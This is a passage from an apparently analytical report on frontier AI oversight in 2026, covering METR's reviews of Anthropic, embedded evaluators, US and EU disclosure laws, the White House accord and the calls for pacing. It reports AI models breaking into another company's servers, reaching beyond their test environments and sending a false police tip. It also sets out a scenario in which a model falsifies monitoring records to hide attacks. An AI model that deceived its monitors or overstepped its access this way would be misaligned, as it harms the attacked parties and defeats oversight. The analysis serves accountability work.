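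METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But it thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Anthropic also cites the models' limited covert abilities, but adds that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that its monitoring and restrictions would probably prevent many of the possible harms. A model too weak to carry out serious sabotage is safe whatever its aims, but the next model may not be so weak. So if METR is right about why the risk was low, Anthropic cannot assume that it will stay low.

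Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a serious criticism, because a reassuring result means little if the same methods would also have produced it when the risk was high. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader sees a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that the methods are always right when the risk is low. If they miss a high risk 10% of the time, a finding of "low" reduces the reader's estimate to about 2%. If they miss it 80% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 17%. METR could therefore share Anthropic's conclusion and still think the report did little to support it.

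The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring, an important safeguard, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the examples, since a description of what its monitors miss could help someone evade them. But without publishing the examples, METR could still tell readers that they made the monitoring look weaker.

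The review came out 67 days after the risk report and 97 days after 15 July, the date the report's assessment was based on. The policy's 30-day target starts when reviewers receive a report, so the publication dates do not show whether METR would have met it. But with delays this long, an outside verdict can arrive after a company has started using newer models.

### Evaluators with employee-like access

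Anthropic had promised closer scrutiny in September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed it to admitting embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did the same. They would check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei regards the evaluators as the main way to verify any promise to slow down.

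On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first of these evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will look for weaknesses in the models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to employees. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what the evaluators should see or how they should report it.

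METR's team followed in October. Its six members have company computers and office space, and can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their findings (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). This is a clear improvement on the terms of the October review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face.

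Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a METR pilot study early in 2026 of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might escape their control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. But the pilot's assessment window was only a month long, whereas Amodei promised continuing access. OpenAI later went to METR about the Hugging Face incident, and then fired Korbak, its contact for the evaluators.

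*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both expanding their work with outside evaluators. It also reports doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. Access cannot make up for poor tests, since even an evaluator with an office at Anthropic has to work out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

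### What METR could see but not show

When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, greater access let it follow progress inside the company, including models that the public never got to use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, METR received test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and interviewed researchers. METR also learned when each model had become available to most employees.

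Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many tests. It gave 1.9 in METR's main analysis, but from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficult the tests were. METR also estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October.

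METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said, on average, that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish, and many of the extra experiments they run may lead nowhere. A company that published only the polls would give a very misleading picture of its progress.

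METR's access also corrected the public's understanding of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up below a factor of 2, but in the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall effect exceeded 2.

But readers can't check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to say whether the missing evidence mattered. Anthropic said it redacted the material because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as Responsible Scaling Officer, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

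Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but removed nothing from it, whereas it removed a great deal from the November assessment. This is probably because the October review was mostly about weaknesses in safety work, while the assessment was about how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and why. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, information about capabilities can make competitors less careful, so Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight. But the redactions also protect its commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell which motive mattered more. Rivals could still learn from METR's main finding that Anthropic was speeding up, though the redactions may have kept them from learning how.

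### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it said when announcing the partnership that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). It is big enough to survive without Anthropic, but a harsh assessment of Anthropic could damage a valuable relationship. In October Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It is debatable whether Accenture meets that standard.

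METR's possible conflicts are more personal. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers with such ties, but not friends. People who study AI safety often know one another, so excluding friends might leave few qualified reviewers.

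METR has repeatedly published criticism that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid, so Gyges goes too far in arguing that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it. The objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's access is stronger. It still applies under the terms Anthropic announced in October, after Gyges wrote, because they protect METR's freedom to publish but not its continued access. Anthropic can also refuse individual requests for information. An evaluator that expects to need access in the future has a reason to be polite now, even if nobody threatens it. METR's main protection for now is that ending the arrangement would embarrass Anthropic.

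Nobody at METR or Accenture can stop a release. An evaluator can influence Anthropic's executives in private or criticise them in public, and perhaps persuade the board or the trust to object. That may be enough when a company is undecided, but it would matter less if the executives were convinced that a delay would let a more careless rival win.

Evaluators may also miss problems that the company has not noticed. In August Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer who relied on the company's description of its safeguards could not have known about it. Embedded evaluators have a better chance of finding such problems because they can inspect the systems and question the people who run them. But METR has six evaluators at a company that has hired thousands of people, so they can inspect only a small part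 of its work.

The evaluators' access would be more useful if they chose which records to examine without telling Anthropic in advance, so that the company could not prepare only the records it expected them to read. They could also publish how many requests Anthropic refused, with a general description of each, to show readers where the assessment had gaps without revealing trade secrets. For the assessment published in November, METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to test the unreleased models itself. Testing them would have given it evidence that did not depend on Anthropic's own measurements.

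In November Amodei proposed that the law require frontier developers to host embedded evaluators. If the law also guaranteed the evaluators' access, a company could no longer send them away for writing an unwelcome report.

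## Disclosure laws and the White House accord

Evaluators like METR work only at companies that invite them, so a competitor can keep its work private. A disclosure law applies to every company within its scope, so none has to disclose before its competitors do. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws that make frontier developers disclose some of their safety work. The United States has no equivalent federal law, but six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026.

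### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI. A year later he signed the milder SB 53, as Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) recounts. FPF's *California’s SB 53* reports that he called the law a blueprint for other states.

The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later training. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

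A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of internal use. If the company makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outsiders were involved. It can publish this information in a system card.

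Assessments of internal use stay private, but large developers send summaries of them to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This gives officials some of the information Stix and colleagues wanted them to have about unreleased models.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53 word for word. The legislature had first passed a tougher version, which banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated weaker terms, but lawmakers kept their shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Hochul signed the final text in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier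 AI Models* (2026).

New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. The office can write further rules, and any change in the schedule for private reports needs its approval. A large developer must file a statement naming its main owners and the people officials should contact before it builds, releases or operates a frontier model in the state. Large developers also share the cost of running the office.

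Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. California requires a company to describe its use of outside assessors but does not require it to hire any.

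### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test these models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

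A code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these general duties into detailed steps. Companies that sign it send the AI Office their full safety framework, and a report on each model by the time it is released. They must have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified ones. They publish only summaries, and only where these would help people assess or reduce the risks.

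Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, for models built, released or operating in New York | Providers of models presumed risky above 10²⁵ operations |
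| **What they publish** | Safety framework; summary of risk assessments for each new model | The same | Summary of training data; safety summaries where needed |
| **What only officials get** | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risks | The same, plus a statement of ownership | Full framework and model reports; incident reports |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
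| **Outside checks** | None required | None required | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but allow reasonable statements made in good faith. Smaller frontier developers have to publish basic facts about their models, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the fines in both laws apply only to large developers. A company that had raised billions of dollars from investors but had nothing to sell could train a frontier model without publishing a safety framework.

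### Who would learn of a serious incident

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" the same way. The definition covers a catastrophe that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage. It also covers loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, if someone is hurt. The only other incident that counts is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This counts even if nobody is hurt, but not if it happens during a test designed to provoke deception.

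Suppose a large developer sells a model in America and Europe, and its own engineers use it too. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the engineers find strong evidence that the model has been falsifying the records its monitors rely on, to hide attacks on another company's servers. An investigation confirms this on Friday 5 March. Nobody is hurt, but the developer accepts that the behaviour makes a catastrophe more likely. It has signed the European code, which gives companies five days to report a serious cyberattack.

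| Who learns | Latest date |
|---|---|
| New York's AI office | 9 a.m. on 4 March |
| The EU's AI Office | 6 March |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | 16 March, or 20 March if "discovery" means the end of the investigation |
| The company whose servers the model attacked | No deadline in these rules |
| The public | January 2028 at the earliest, without the developer's name |

New York's deadline comes first because its 72 hours start once the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and a cautious lawyer might argue that this happens only when the facts are certain. Both states' offices can pass the report to other parts of government, but neither has to warn the public or the developer's competitors, who may be running models with the same fault. Other laws, such as those on data breaches,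 might require the developer to tell the victim.

The public gets only an annual report with combined, anonymous figures. California's first is due from January 2027 and New York's a year later. The published numbers could be very low even after a bad year, because the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. The false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police plainly falls outside it. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so it would count in California only as deception of the developer. It happened during a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether it counts. Outsiders cannot use California's public-records law to find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because such reports are exempt.

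The European code covers cyberattacks even when nobody is hurt, so it would apply to more of the incidents that have occurred. But reports under the code also go to officials, and because the Act exempts research, it is disputed whether the code covers internal tests.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord asks companies that train or deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

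- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems

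This is more demanding than SB 53 because it calls for an outside auditor and covers training as well as release. The passage on hacking addresses failures that have already happened. Mascellino notes that Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, had disclosed a test in which a model reached beyond its intended environment.

But the reports go to the company's own directors. None of the four layers requires a company to publish an auditor's findings or send them to the government, and a signatory could choose a friendly auditor and limit what it examines. A board committee may also have little power over a founder. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so its directors serve only as long as he wants them to. OpenAI's directors had more formal independence when they dismissed Altman in 2023, but they still could not keep him out.

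The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord does acknowledge that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as an achievement in itself.

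It is hard to tell whether the accord has changed anything. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories already followed several of the practices. Like the promise Google made at the Seoul summit, the accord depends on the companies' goodwill. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Those meetings may matter more than the four layers, because a later law could adopt the resulting standards.

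A separate federal arrangement gives officials, but not the public, more information about frontier models. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process for the government to review these models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a partnership with developers that would not stifle them. In September a group of policy organisations asked Trump to publish the still-confidential framework for the reviews. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), says the process gives the government priority access. Without the framework, outsiders cannot see what standard officials apply to the models they review.

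### How a common rule changes the calculation

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it argued that without such a law, developers would have a growing incentive to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A common rule removes part of that incentive. In 2025, Google and xAI each published safety results weeks after a launch. A large developer that did this now would break Californian law, so a careful company no longer gives its rivals a head start by finishing its safety report before launch.

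The American fines are too small to do much more. Anthropic took in about $7.7 million an hour in the third quarter of 2026, so California's maximum fine equals roughly eight minutes of its revenue and New York's $3 million fine equals 23 minutes. These fines would barely change the payoffs in the table for two companies. Three percent of a year's revenue at the same rate would be about $2 billion, so the European penalty could matter even to a company of Anthropic's size. The embarrassment of a public lawsuit may deter a company more than an American fine.

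The state laws could also change what companies believe about each other. In the repeated version of the game, a company is cautious only if it is confident enough that its rival will be too. A framework that the rival must follow by law is better evidence of that caution than a blog post. But only officials receive the information that would help most, which is how rivals use their unreleased models. Keeping this information from competitors protects against the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader becomes less careful after learning that a rival is close, but it does little to build trust.

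The state laws also let each developer decide how strict its framework is. A company can be fined for breaking its own rules, but it can weaken them if it publishes the new text and explains why. Competitors can therefore lower their standards one after another without breaking the law. The risk of a fine also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises to precise ones.

The laws' coverage is also weak, because a capable model can fall below their computing thresholds. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each piece of text in the training data. Active parameters are the adjustable numbers a model uses to process each piece of text. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion of them and learned from 14.8 trillion pieces of text, which gives an estimate of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a thirtieth of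 the American threshold and a third of the European one, yet V3 was the basis for the DeepSeek model that matched OpenAI's o1. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions, but the legislature would have to act on its advice.

Disclosure laws are hard to enforce against foreign developers, even when their models are large enough to be covered. New York's law applies to a foreign model that operates in the state, but the state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no offices or assets in America. If the company has published its model's weights, anyone can run the model without its help. The European Union can restrict a company's access to the European market, which is a more serious threat to a developer that wants customers there, but neither measure constrains a company that sells only in its own country.

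Companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish, as well as details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they remove, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This is better than silent omission, but neither California nor New York requires an official to approve the redactions, and METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows how much redactions can hide.

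Even an unredacted report may be wrong. Under SB 53, an honest mistake like the survey error that METR found in Anthropic's February report would probably be lawful, and readers would have no way to notice it. Illinois's audits should help from 2028 if the auditors test whether safeguards work, not just whether the right documents exist.

### Early signs of compliance

In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. This made clear which document the law would apply to. It also means the company may face no legal penalty for breaking a promise made only in the voluntary policy. That policy contained the promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped two months later.

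The first prominent accusation of a breach came within weeks. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as a "High" cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work independently for long periods.

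The Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI shows that outsiders can now accuse the company of breaking the law, whereas before 2026 they could say only that it had broken its word. But OpenAI had written the ambiguous sentence itself and was now explaining what it meant. The Midas Project could not ask a court to decide whether the explanation was reasonable, because only California's Attorney General can sue under the act.

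Large developers can already register in New York ahead of the January start date, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). European authorities have gone furthest so far, with the AI Office's inquiries into the July incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Objections to the laws

Opponents say disclosure takes money and time that companies could spend on the work itself, but publishing seems to cost little. Both state laws note that the major developers already wrote safety frameworks voluntarily, and a company with over $500 million in revenue can afford to keep one up to date. An independent audit costs more, especially if auditors need deep access to a company's systems, so the Illinois law will be a better test of this objection.

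A related complaint is that each state adds its own rules. Wiley notes that New York's 72-hour deadline departs markedly from California's 15 days, and calls the result another unique state standard. So far the differences are manageable. The two states define a critical safety incident almost identically, so a company can write one report and send it to both within 72 hours. Each state can also accept reports made under an equivalent or stricter federal rule, if one is passed. The complaint will become stronger if more states pass such laws and their requirements contradict one another, which the current ones do not.

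Rules can favour large companies, which have lawyers and compliance staff that smaller competitors lack. The state laws largely avoid this problem because start-ups below the revenue threshold are exempt from the main duties and the fines. The European Act has no such threshold for its main duties. The concern applies most strongly to the accord, because the companies that signed it will meet to write standards that smaller developers may later have to follow.

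The security objection is harder to dismiss. A detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities could help an attacker, and an account of its training could help a foreign competitor. Redactions and private reports reduce that danger, but hackers may target the government offices that hold the private reports. California must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The act calls for summaries rather than technical records, which limits both what a thief could learn and what officials can check.

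### Congress and the state laws

In September 2026 members of Congress were considering several ways to regulate frontier AI. Senate negotiators had a draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty to take reasonable precautions (a "duty of care"), let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and John Kennedy proposed a "kill switch", but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for votes.

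Kennedy tried to advance the proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The attempt failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). By then Congress had almost run out of time to act before the November elections, as Everett and Gold observed in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026).

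*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on the day of the White House accord that the negotiations had stalled and that senators might not introduce a joint bill before the election. A Republican objection then blocked a safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, who vowed to keep pushing it, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The companies thus promised to police themselves just as a law to police them was becoming less likely. The timing does not show that the accord caused the bills to fail, since the talks had stalled before anyone signed it.

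Trump responded with new institutions rather than new duties. On 4 October, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence would lead a group that included Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The dispute over pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law, has lasted longer than any of these bills. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration also needs Congress to act. In its National Policy Framework, it asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, but this is still only a proposal, according to AGORA's *White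 House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

One national rule would have advantages over three state laws. It would apply in every state, and federal agencies have access to intelligence and security expertise that a state emergency office lacks. The Senate draft offered something substantial in exchange, a power to block unsafe models, which goes well beyond anything in the state laws. But a federal law that replaced the state laws with only voluntary promises would leave companies freer to cut corners than they are now. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes strong AI legislation much more likely, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

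## The 2026 calls to slow down together

The disclosure laws require frontier developers to reveal some of what they do, but don't limit how fast they can develop AI. In 2026 several of these developers called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. In the payoff table for two companies, pacing would be an agreement that both be cautious. By the end of November Amodei had outlined a law that would require pacing, but the companies had not announced any joint limit of their own.

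### Anthropic's case for an optional pause

The first explicit call from a frontier developer came on 4 June, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. It was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic did not think its models could do this yet, but it had measured rapid progress on parts of the job. It asks each new Claude model to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 Claude made the code run about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

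Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that safety research and institutions could catch up. It expected to take part if it could verify that other developers at or near the frontier were doing so too. Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic thought a company stopping alone would achieve much less, because this would mainly change who was in the lead.

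This statement required little of Anthropic, since nobody had built the means of verification it depended on. It was still useful, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model of a continuing race, companies hold back only if each expects the others to hold back in response, and Anthropic had now said publicly that it expected to do so.

OpenAI had published its own position the day before. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company wrote that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group", and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules.

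### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of competing companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by Mowshowitz, reprints it in full. The signers warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control them. They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

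The signers were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause now but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party's support (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), contains a copy of the public list of signatures as it stood that day. The list had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI fired soon afterwards, also signed. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

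Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. Even so, 267 of the first signers withheld their names, and most employees did not sign. One early estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, was that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The letter is better evidence of what senior researchers thought than of opinion across the companies.

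The government had already shown that it could hold back individual models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But officials acted with few published rules. Outside experts told Nolan that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold all of them to the same standard at the same time.

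### Amodei's change of mind

In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI untenable, because other companies would build it nearly as fast and authoritarian countries would keep going anyway. He advised governments to intervene "as surgically as possible", a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

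On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

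Amodei still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying those models could not have taught researchers much about these dangers. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

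He proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it.

On 4 September, eight days before he asked for an agreement between companies, the lead sponsors of the three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).

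Karpf reported that Altman and Musk responded favourably to the essay. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also backed it within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented.

### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel with an outline for federal legislation. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now proposed five legal requirements for companies at or near the frontier:

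- They would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test their models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- They would have to host embedded evaluators.
- They would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
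- They could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The newest idea is a waiting period, and *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the details. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it during those 14 days for research on making future models more capable, though staff can still use it for safety and security work.

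A wait of this kind delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the older model. If the new model would make them *k* times as fast, the work they do in a wait of *W* days would have taken *W*/*k* days with the new model. The wait therefore delays progress by *W*(1 − 1/*k*) days.

| Length of wait | Delay if *k* = 1.5 | Delay if *k* = 2 | Delay if *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
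| 14 days | 5 days | 7 days | 11 days |
| 60 days | 20 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 45 days | 68 days |

The delay is longer the more a new model speeds up research, so the rule would have the greatest effect in the situation Amodei fears. But a company might avoid a legally required delay by improving its models in small steps, none of which counted as a significant increase in capability.

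### What the companies did next

Companies that endorsed pacing kept releasing stronger models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks on 18 November. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 November Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest leap. The next day, Amodei asked Congress to limit self-improvement. Anthropic had itself published a system card for a new model on 9 November.

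OpenAI and Anthropic also held some work back. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and paused some of its training after its own incidents. Anthropic delayed pre-training from November to January at the earliest and paused general releases until its classifiers get better at detecting misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, and Constantin reports that more than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

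Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be half its lead. It would probably lose less than that, since its researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait. Outsiders also have to rely on Anthropic's own account of when it had planned to start.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, and Parekh puts the early rise at about 8%. This is some evidence that a company can afford to slow down alone, at least for a few weeks. Investors might react very differently to a delay of a year.

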